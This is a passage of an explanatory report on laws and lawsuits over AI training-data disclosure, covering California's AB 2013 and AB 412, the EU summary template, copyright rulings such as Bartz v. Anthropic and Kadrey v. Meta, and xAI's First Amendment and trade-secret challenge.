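The documentation has to cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are acceptable
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label in labelled data and the general characteristics of other data
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
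6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the collection took place, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Half of these are yes-or-no questions, and most of the answers are predictable for a large model, because anyone who trains on the open web uses copyrighted material and personal information. The sources and collection dates are more informative. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok learned from her drawings. She may get the name of a dataset and a time period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable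 list of works.

AB 2013 exempts systems whose only purpose is either security and integrity or the operation of aircraft in US airspace. It also exempts national security, military or defence systems available only to a federal entity. It does not set a fine or name an enforcing agency. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, discuss possible enforcement through the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. xAI is challenging AB 2013 in court.

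| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies generative AI for the public in California |
| Older systems | Models from before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Systems released since 2022 were due by 1 January 2026; earlier ones are outside the law unless updated |
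| Format | Fixed form | Free, provided it covers the twelve topics |
| Stages covered | All training, including post-training | Training, testing, validation and fine-tuning |
| Crawled websites | The top 10% of domains, with a lower limit for smaller companies | The sources or owners of datasets, but no list of domains |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed it, plus its sources or owners |
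| Opt-outs by copyright holders | The developer describes how it respected them | Not covered |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | None in the law itself |

A company subject to both laws can't simply post the EU form in California. For example, the form has no field for the date the developer first used each dataset or for how the data serves the system's purpose. California's wording is also stricter about licensed data, because "sources or owners" could include the publishers that the EU lets a developer leave unnamed. California's law requires only a "high-level summary", so it's unclear how specific the answer has to be.

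The applicant whose CV came fortieth might learn more under the California law. The vendor fine-tuned its model on the employer's past hiring decisions, and fine-tuning counts as training under AB 2013. The vendor would have to name the source of that data and the kinds of label, which here might be "interviewed" and "rejected". Under the EU law, a vendor that fine-tunes a model does not necessarily become the developer of a new general-purpose model. The template's section on user data also leaves out customer data used to adapt a model for a specific purpose. But AB 2013 might not apply either, because the vendor could argue that software it sells only to employers is not for "members of the public".

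### Projects that publish the training data

Some developers publish more than a summary. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases its OLMo language models together with their training data, code and intermediate versions. Dolma, the collection behind the first OLMo models, contained about three trillion tokens, and anyone could download it. The novelist could search it for her chapter and, if it was there, see the exact text the institute had collected.

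The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in 2025. Its developers published the scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources, and applied website owners' more recent opt-outs to pages that crawlers had collected years earlier. If the novelist had blocked AI crawlers after someone copied her chapter, the Apertus team could still have removed the chapter from the older crawl. The AI Accountability Lab gives the Apertus summary one of its highest grades.

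These projects show that even teams with far less money than the largest companies can handle the technical work of building a document index. They don't show that every developer could publish all its data, because OLMo and Apertus rely mainly on data that was already public. A commercial developer may also use private conversations, which it should not publish, and licensed archives, which its contracts may forbid it to release. It could still index its web data separately.

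Even with the data in hand, nobody can read three trillion tokens. In 2025, the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that links a model's answer to its training text. It works in four steps:

1. It looks for stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, using a sorted index that makes this possible within seconds.
2. It keeps the longest and most distinctive stretches and ignores common phrases.
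3. It retrieves training documents that contain them.
4. It ranks those documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

If an OLMo model reproduced a paragraph from the novelist's chapter, the tool could find the page. It would miss a close paraphrase, because it searches only for exact matches. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. The same sentence may appear in hundreds of documents, and the model may have produced a short phrase without relying on any of them.

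### What a bias researcher can learn

The Commission hopes that companies building on a model will use its summary to judge how diverse the data is and to reduce discrimination where necessary. Readers can also use a summary to decide what to test. If it shows little data in Polish, a deployer in Warsaw has good reason to run its own bias tests in Polish rather than rely on English results. If it names another model as the source of synthetic data, a researcher can run the same paired test on both models. Similar gaps would suggest the bias passed from one model to the other, though both could also have learned it from similar web pages.

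Summaries are much less useful for explaining a gap that a test has already found. The EU template does not require the proportions of different sources, so readers may be unable to tell whether a forum full of abuse supplied 0.01% of the text or 10%. It also does not require a breakdown by dialect. A summary that lists only "English" doesn't show how often African American Vernacular English appeared in training or in what contexts, so it can't help explain the dialect bias described earlier. Summaries may also omit details of post-training, a suspected cause of the reversed racial gap in hiring tests. A summary might mention that people rated the model's answers, but neither law requires the developer to publish the instructions those people followed.

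A researcher with the full data can test explanations for a bias. If she suspects that a model scores women lower for accounting jobs because its training text mostly portrays accountants as men, she can search the data for passages about accountants and count how many describe women. If the imbalance is large, she can train two small models, one on the original data and one on a version with balanced passages, and run the same paired test on both. A smaller gap between men's and women's scores in the second model would be evidence that the imbalance contributes to the bias. However, training even small models is expensive, and the same change in data may not have the same effect on a large model.

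OLMoTrace would not help her much with a hiring tool. It needs a distinctive stretch of text to search for, and a tool that outputs only "yes" or "7 out of 10" doesn't produce one. Knowing what labels the vendor used would help her more. If they were past hiring decisions, she could ask the employer for those records and calculate their impact ratio before testing the tool.

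## Copyright and the disclosure of training data

A novelist who learns that a developer trained a model on her first chapter could offer the developer a licence, opt out of future training, or sue. Only the developer can tell her, but doing so may give her the evidence for a lawsuit. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend disclosing as little as the law allows.

### Copying, naming and republishing

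Copying a book to train a model, naming the book and republishing its text carry different legal risks.

Copyright law normally lets only the owner copy a work, so a developer that copies a book for training needs permission or an exception. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied and the effect on its market. The EU has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content.

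Naming a book doesn't copy its text, and copyright doesn't protect a title. A developer that names its training sources may still give an author evidence for a copyright claim, break a confidentiality clause or reveal what it considers a trade secret. Republishing the text is the hardest form of disclosure to defend, because people can then read the book without buying it.

Books3 is a collection of about 197,000 pirated books in plain text. Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, released it in 2020 so that people outside large companies could train models on books. In February 2023, Meta named Books3 as a source in its paper on the first Llama model. That July, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, and their complaint cited the paper. In August, the website hosting the collection removed it after the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, complained. *The Atlantic* then published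 a search tool that let authors look up their names without seeing any of the books' text.

The takedown stopped one site from distributing the books, but it didn't change any model already trained on them or remove private copies. It also made the collection harder for outside researchers to examine. The search tool gave authors what they needed without distributing the books.

Meta's Llama 2 paper, published eleven days after authors sued the company, named no book collection. The lawsuit probably doesn't explain the omission, since it came so soon before the paper, but other developers could see that naming a source had helped authors sue.

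### What courts have decided about training

By June 2026, trial courts had ruled directly on AI training in only three American copyright cases, according to *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a disclosure bill. Dozens more cases were pending.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered each kind of copy separately. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it began buying printed books, which it scanned and destroyed. Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use and "quintessentially transformative", because the model used them to produce something different. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was lawful, since each scan replaced a paper copy. But he refused to treat the pirated copies as fair use, some of which Anthropic had kept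 without using them for training. He did not decide whether outputs that reproduced the books would infringe copyright.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than go to trial over the pirated copies, and another judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 per infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for 482,000 books could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion.

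The settlement also produced a searchable list of the books it covers. An author who finds her book there knows that Anthropic downloaded it, but not whether the company used it to train a model.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in June 2025, but his reasoning was much less favourable to the industry. Meta had tried to license books from publishers, found this harder than expected and turned to shadow libraries, websites that distribute pirated books. Chhabria found that training on the thirteen authors' books was fair use because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Llama's output would flood the market with competing works. He added that plaintiffs with better evidence of market harm "will often win". Plaintiffs who learn that a developer used their books also have to show how the model affected their sales.

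In June 2026, the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that courts had already reached different answers (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). Another part of their case continues, over whether Meta also distributed pirated books when it downloaded them by BitTorrent, whose users normally upload pieces of a file to one another while downloading it. Meta argues that the uploading was inherent in BitTorrent and part of a fair use. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reports that other plaintiffs call the uploading a setting that Meta chose not to change.

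The music publishers' case against Anthropic tests how copyright law applies when a model reproduces the works it was trained on. Universal, Concord and ABKCO say that Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics of 499 songs and that Claude supplied those lyrics, distorted versions of them and substitutes for them when asked. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) summarises their argument that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* don't protect Anthropic, because the authors in those cases showed no infringing output. The publishers also argue that AI-written lyrics dilute the market for human ones, the kind of harm Chhabria said the authors had failed to prove.

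Anthropic says that its training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in the output. On 21 October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to the fair-use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a hearing later that month, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not ruled by then. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in early November but let them amend the claims, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

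The third ruling on training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on material derived from the legal database Westlaw after its owner, Thomson Reuters, refused Ross a licence. The court rejected the fair-use defence because Ross was building a direct competitor. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard Ross's appeal in June 2026. The case is a weak guide to chatbots, since Ross's tool found existing legal texts and did not write new ones.

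In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers. GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in a model's weights was itself copying. It held that the EU exception for text and data mining covers copying for analysis but not this lasting storage, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

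GEMA did not need a list of training data because its evidence came from the model's outputs. The same method works less well for the novelist, because models memorise famous texts that appear on thousands of pages far more readily than a chapter that appears on one. A model that doesn't reproduce her chapter may still have been trained on it.

### How legality changes the cost of disclosure

The legal risk of accurately listing the books in a training set depends heavily on how the developer got its copies. A developer that bought and scanned them can name them at little risk if other courts follow *Bartz*, but one that downloaded them from a pirate site may be admitting to infringement even if the training itself was lawful.

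Suppose a developer used 200,000 pirated novels and would have to pay $3,000 for each if authors sued successfully. Its liability, *L*, would be $600 million. Let *d* be the probability that it has to pay if it names the books, and *s* the probability if it stays silent. Silence then saves it, on average:

(d − s) × L

If *d* is 80% and *s* is 30%, staying silent saves the company $300 million. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion would face a maximum EU fine of €60 million for withholding a training-data summary. If it cared only about money, it would stay silent even if the fine were certain. If it had bought the books and *L* were close to zero, it would not have this reason to stay silent. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why a disclosure law may work well for developers with lawful sources and badly for those with the most to hide.

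Anthropic's position in the lyrics case fits this reasoning. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges training Claude on the lyrics. It can acknowledge this because its defence is that such training is legal. But it did so after the publishers had sued, when it would have had to produce its records anyway, so the admission is not evidence that the company would volunteer a list to people who haven't sued.

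A disclosure can also involve a company in somebody else's lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted using books from shadow libraries, according to Van der Sar. In August 2026, the plaintiffs in three cases against Meta demanded OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of how they had downloaded the books, hoping to show that BitTorrent works without uploading. A judge refused the demand because the plaintiffs' experts could test the software themselves.

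Clear legal permission to train would make developers more willing to disclose their training data, but would make the disclosures less useful to authors. Opponents of disclosure bills point out that if any training on a lawfully bought copy were fair use, the novelist could learn that a developer had used her book and still have no claim. The California committee replied that no blanket rule exists, because fair use depends on how the developer got the copy and how the model affects the market. The committee is right under current rulings, and how a developer obtained a work is among the most valuable things it could disclose.

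### The European opt-out

Under Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. For material online, the owner should make this reservation in a form that software can read. A separate exception for scientific research organisations has no opt-out.

The usual method is a robots.txt file, which sets rules for crawlers by name. The novelist can use it to block a training crawler and still admit search engines' crawlers. If a developer doesn't publish its crawler's name, she must either leave her site open to it or block every crawler, including those of search engines. If she knows the name, she can also search her server's logs for it to find out whether the crawler has visited.

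A writer who wants to keep her chapter out of AI training needs to know every crawler that might collect it. One company may use several crawlers for different purposes, and a developer can also get the chapter from Common Crawl, whose crawler has its own name. The writer also needs to know what each crawler is for, because blocking the wrong one could remove her work from an AI search tool without keeping it out of training.

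The date of copying matters because a reservation doesn't affect copies already made. Suppose a writer blocks a crawler on 1 March 2025. If the developer copied her chapter in January, it could rely on the exception, but if it did so in June, it ignored a valid reservation. She can't tell which happened from a summary that gives only the year.

Another reason to record download dates is that the result of a copyright case can depend on the year of the download. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes links to billions of online images with their descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs in 2021 to check that it matched its description. The photo agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, but they were written in ordinary English. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, partly because Kneschke had not shown that software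 in 2021 could have understood those terms. The same wording might count as machine-readable today.

Even with names and dates, the opt-out protects a web address better than it protects a work. If a fan has copied the novelist's chapter to a forum, her robots.txt file has no effect there. An author whose publisher controls the website can't edit the file.

In *The Battle for Data*, a brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out against a rule that would require developers to obtain a licence first. He estimates that the opt-out would preserve €942 billion of potential additional EU output by 2035 compared with mandatory licensing, and that having no restrictions would add another €258 billion. Meta paid for the research, according to a footnote in the brief.

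The estimates assume that mandatory licensing would substantially slow AI development, so they can't be evidence that it would. The argument about the cost of negotiating is more convincing, because a developer that needs separate permission for every web page has to find millions of owners, any of whom can refuse. Meta's abandoned negotiations with book publishers suggest that negotiating is a problem even when owners are easy to find. Biga also argues that an opt-out works only if reservations are standardised and machine-readable. The novelist would benefit from that too, but she could check that developers had complied only if they published the names of their crawlers and the dates of their crawls.

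### California's attempt at work-level disclosure

California's AB 412 would have given copyright owners a direct answer about individual works. The final version, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), worked like this:

1. The owner would use a form on the developer's website to prove her identity and provide her works' registration numbers from the US Copyright Office.
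2. The developer would search its training datasets and other relevant records for exact or substantially similar copies.
3. Within 30 days, it would send her a list of any of her works that it found.
4. If it failed to answer, she could give it notice and another 30 days to put this right.
5. If it still didn't answer, she could sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation.

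An owner could generally make one request per quarter about each model, but each request could cover many works. The bill exempted models trained only on freely available public datasets, properly licensed material or the developer's own works.

The sponsors were the Concept Art Association and unions or associations representing actors and voice actors. They wanted artists to be able to enforce their rights or negotiate payment. They also argued that developers would benefit because they could reassure copyright owners whose works they hadn't used.

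The committee's analysis adds a legal reason for such a law. Two artists can independently create similar pictures without infringing, so an artist who sues has to show that the other party copied her work or at least had access to it. A famous artist can cite how widely her work has circulated. An obscure one may have no evidence of access unless the developer checks its records, and at present she has to sue to learn whether those records support her claim.

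The best-known objection to California's AB 412 is that developers couldn't comply with it. Mullin (2026) makes this argument in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, an article from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that Techdirt republished. Mullin points out that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works. Some registrations don't include a public sample of the work, and a software company can register its code without revealing it. Mullin also warns that large companies could hire lawyers to cope with the bill, while small developers might give up.

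The final version largely avoids this problem because the copyright owner starts the process by identifying her works. The developer then has to search only for those works, rather than match trillions of tokens against the whole register.

A registration number doesn't contain the text of a book, so the developer needs something else to compare with its data. The bill said that owners didn't have to send a copy in a form suitable for training. That protected authors from having to give the developer the text they were trying to withhold, but it could also have left the developer with nothing to search for.

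Approximate fingerprints, which the bill mentioned, could solve this because, unlike ordinary ones, they still match after small changes to a text. To make one, software splits a text into overlapping sequences of, for example, eight words and computes a short code for each. A chapter of 5,000 words contains 4,993 such sequences, and changing one word affects at most eight of them. The novelist could compute the codes on her own computer and send only those to the developer, who could look for documents that share most of them. The method would miss a thorough paraphrase, and a long quotation in a review could produce a partial match, so someone would have to check the results.

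An industry coalition raised further objections, including the exposure of proprietary information and the size of the penalties. If a developer ignored 1,000 valid requests for ten days after the deadline, the daily penalties would total $10 million. A developer that made an honest mistake could have avoided a lawsuit by answering within the second 30-day period, but this would not have helped a developer that couldn't search its data at all.

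The bill also had a gap that favoured developers, because it required them to keep the owners' requests but not the training data or records of its contents. A developer that had deleted a dataset could search everything it still held and truthfully report no match.

The California Assembly passed A.B. 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, but legislators then postponed it to the following year (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*). Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, by 6–2 and 12–0 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). The Senate's appropriations committee held it back on 13 August, which ended its chances for the session, so supporters will need to introduce a new bill.

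### Britain's continuing review

In Britain, the House of Lords also voted repeatedly in 2025 to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. The House of Commons rejected the amendments, and the resulting law required the government only to report on the subject. The report, published in March 2026, found that creative industries supported more transparency but that there was disagreement about what developers should disclose. The government announced a review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on input transparency (disclosing what goes into a model).

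*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to Parliament, asked for a legal duty to disclose works in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. The government replied on 27 August 2026, after the petition passed 10,000 signatures. It accepted that transparency "can help right holders assert their rights" but did not commit to legislation. It is asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, and it will consider a legal duty as part of the review.

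The reply gave no deadline for a decision. The petition was due to close on 29 October, and at 10,463 signatures it was far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government has a fair reason to work out the details first, since AB 412 changed substantially as legislators tried to make it workable. But creators can't recover lost records, and the government could require that records be kept before there is agreement on who may see them.

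### Possible compromises

Four proposals try to give creators something useful without making every developer publish a complete list.

| Proposal | What the novelist would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | An answer about text she submits | The answer may still be evidence against the developer |
| Confidential register | A check by an official who can see the full list | Deciding whether courts can use the register |
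| Presumption of use | A case that can proceed unless the developer disproves her claim | Proving that a work was absent from a huge dataset |
| Collective licence | A share of a common fee | Dividing the money, and respecting authors who refuse |

Search tools already exist for some public datasets. Have I Been Trained?, released in 2022, lets artists search the images LAION links to. A developer could offer the same service for private data without revealing the rest of its collection. Competitors would learn little from it, particularly if users had to prove they owned the works they searched for. Copyright owners could still use the search results in court, so a developer with pirated sources would have as much reason to resist a search tool as a published list.

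With a confidential register, the developer would file its full list with a regulator or another independent body. This protects trade secrets better than publication, but it doesn't settle whether authors may use the register in a lawsuit. If they can, developers will fear it for the same reason they fear publishing, but otherwise the novelist might learn that a company used her book and be unable to prove it. The regulator could instead certify to a work's owner that the developer used it, which would give the novelist her evidence and keep the rest of the list secret.

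In December 2025, French senators proposed a presumption of use, which shifts the burden of proof to the party that holds the records. Under their bill, if some evidence made it plausible that a developer had used a work, a court would presume that it had unless the developer proved otherwise. Such evidence might include a model's output that reproduced passages from the novelist's chapter.

The case for a presumption of use is strongest where records are missing. In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that no longer exist, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Without a presumption, the loss of such data can hurt authors more than the company that lost it, though the deletion doesn't prove that Meta was hiding anything. Biga, whose research Meta funded,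 counts a presumption of use among the major barriers to data access.

A broad presumption would be unfair to a small developer that used a public web crawl and can't prove that one chapter was absent from it. A narrower presumption could apply only to developers that failed to keep legally required records. A company could then protect itself by logging its sources and keeping fingerprints of the documents, which is much cheaper than storing every document.

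Collective licensing would reduce the need to prove individual infringements. A society representing many authors would sell developers one licence for all the authors' works and divide the fee among them. Developers would negotiate once instead of thousands of times, which answers much of the objection to licensing. GEMA proposed such a licence for music in 2024, asking for 30% of a developer's net income from its generative AI.

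The society would still have to decide who gets the money. If a developer paid $50 million for a million books, an equal split would pay $50 per book, whether the developer had used it or not. Paying according to use would require a list of the works used, but the developer could supply one without fear of a lawsuit over any use the licence covered. Authors who didn't want their work used would need a way to opt out.

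Such a licence is easier to sell where the law gives developers a reason to buy it. In the EU, a society can reserve its members' rights and then charge for permission. In the United States, a developer that can lawfully buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it has much less reason to pay for a licence as well.

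## Can a government compel the disclosure?

A developer that expects disclosure to cost it money can publish as little as possible, or it can ask a court to block the law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done both. On 29 December 2025, three days before California's training-data law took effect, it sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The next day it posted a short summary for its Grok models. *xAI v. Bonta* is now the leading test of whether an American state can make AI companies describe what went into their products. (The company has since renamed itself SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.)

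The law, AB 2013, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics about the training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026, but he rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue yet. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that he did so because xAI had published only a partial summary and evidently meant to publish no more, and the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, and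 the court did not appear to have ruled by early December. Bernal has paused the rest of the case during the appeal, but developers still have to publish summaries of their training data.

### Why it matters whether a summary is commercial speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How much the government has to prove depends on the kind of speech, and American courts could apply any of three tests to AB 2013:

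| Test | When it applies | What California would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel speech with a particular content | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable relationship to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

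Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, but according to the legal publication Lawfare, most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*. Much of the appeal therefore concerns whether a training-data summary counts as commercial speech. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that California calls the summary "classic commercial speech" because it helps consumers choose between models.

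xAI replies that commercial speech only proposes a transaction, as an advert does, and that it has no economic motive to publish a summary it would rather withhold. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, points out that the Supreme Court said only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. It adds that food producers have no economic motive to disclose saturated fat either. The nonprofit is right about motive, because almost no compulsory label would count as commercial speech if a company's reluctance were enough to exclude it.

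xAI has a better argument from *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by Musk's social media company. California had required platforms to report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech. The Ninth Circuit found that this probably violated the First Amendment, because the answers would reveal the companies' opinions on political controversies. xAI sees the same problem in two of AB 2013's topics: how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that nobody disputes why developers clean data. That is true of duplicates and spam, but a developer's reasons for keeping or removing racist posts could be controversial.

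Bernal started from *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on an Oregon drug-pricing law. Under *Stolfi*, a law that makes a company address the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because people can use them to choose between competing models. xAI had argued that the state was really targeting datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and, through them, the models' outputs. Bernal traced that phrase to the California Labor Federation's advocacy documents and found nothing like it in the statute or in any legislator's statement.

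The judge then applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that xAI's claim that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training data strained credulity, but he had too little evidence to judge whether the law went further than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, which fell short of the likelihood required for an injunction.

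A later Ninth Circuit ruling may affect the appeal. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the court ruled on two California climate laws. It held that a company's report of emissions from its own operations is commercial speech, but a report of its suppliers' and customers' emissions is not, because it concerns other people's conduct (WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026)). It also found that California probably can't make companies report their climate-related financial risks, since that requires subjective judgments about a contested subject.

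We can infer that most of AB 2013 falls on the permitted side of this line. When a developer collected its data and whether it paid for that data are facts about its own conduct. Whether the data includes copyrighted work depends partly on other people's rights, but the developer at least holds the data, whereas a manufacturer has to ask its suppliers about emissions or estimate them. The two topics that concern purposes are the most open to challenge because they come closest to requiring a judgment.

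The climate ruling also shows that evidence can matter a great deal under intermediate scrutiny. The court credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut companies' own emissions by about 7–8%. It rejected another state argument, that the law would prevent misleading claims, for lack of support in the record (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)). California would struggle to produce similar studies of training-data summaries because developers have had to publish them for less than a year.

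### Would a list of sources give away trade secrets?

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and a trade secret can count as property. The owner must show that the information is valuable because others don't know it and that she has taken steps to keep it secret. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its reply to the appeals court, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

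Suppose a developer discovers that a publisher's archive of worked engineering exams greatly improves its model's mathematics. If the developer's training-data summary names the publisher, a rival can buy the same archive within weeks, even though the summary contains none of the exams and doesn't reveal how the developer used them. The rival would learn almost nothing if the summary listed the archive only as "licensed educational material".

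California replies that xAI has not identified any particular secret that it would have to publish, and Bernal found the same weakness in xAI's complaint. xAI conceded there that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and argued that the differences matter to competition, but it never alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle. xAI could try to prove this later with specific examples, which companies can usually file under seal. Success might justify withholding the publisher's name, but hardly the dates of a web crawl.

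Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also accuses xAI of inconsistency. In its trade-secret argument at the February hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients, but in its speech argument the company denies that a summary resembles an ingredient label. The comparison helps California less than the nonprofit suggests, because an ingredient list can be both commercial speech and a trade secret. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients in order of quantity, holding that this would take the manufacturers' trade secrets. AB 2013 requires much less, since a summary can be general and give amounts as ranges.

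The strength of a takings claim could also depend on when the developer collected the data. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company has no takings claim over data it gives the government if it knew at the time that the government could disclose them. AB 2013 became law in September 2024 but covers systems released since January 2022. A developer that assembled a secret dataset in 2023 had no such warning, which suggests that its claim is stronger than one over data it collects today.

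xAI also objects to the cost of complying. It told the trial court that it could never recover this money from the state, and that the cost rises with the age of the model (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*). Older records probably are harder to reconstruct. But its further claim that enforcement would "gut the AI industry", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), looks implausible after eleven months in which the law has been in force and the industry has kept growing.

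### How much detail does a "high-level summary" need?

xAI's vagueness claim is that a company can't tell what would satisfy the law. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its twelve topics are not an exhaustive list. Bernal was unpersuaded at this stage. xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, he noted, and a list can give fair warning without being complete. He left open whether a company must also describe systems that it licenses from others and builds into its own, because xAI had not alleged that it has any.

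It is still unclear how specific a summary has to be. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups. If summaries this broad are sufficient, developers can comply without revealing anything a competitor couldn't guess. Neither the statute nor Bernal's order specifies what else a summary would need if they are not.

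California defends its training-data disclosure law against the trade-secret claim by stressing how general the summaries can be, but a very general summary does little to inform the consumer choices that are supposed to justify the law. xAI argues that the information would be useless to consumers and valuable to rivals. Both can be true, because an engineer can learn from a dataset name that means nothing to most customers. But xAI's argument leaves out business customers, who may employ such engineers and could use the summary to choose a model.

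The state could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing an example of an adequate summary. It might accept "public web pages collected from 2021 to 2024, including Common Crawl" but reject "publicly available data". Developers would then know what to write, and judges could weigh the burden and benefit of an actual document.

### Where would the power end?

At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. If a state can compel disclosure of any fact that some customers would like to know, it could demand the names of a model's engineers or the politics of the people who rated its answers. xAI says California's only justification is "mere consumer curiosity". The phrase recalls a 1996 case in which another federal appeals court blocked Vermont's compulsory labels for milk from cows treated with a growth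 hormone. The court held that curiosity alone could not justify the labels, partly because regulators had found no significant difference in the milk.

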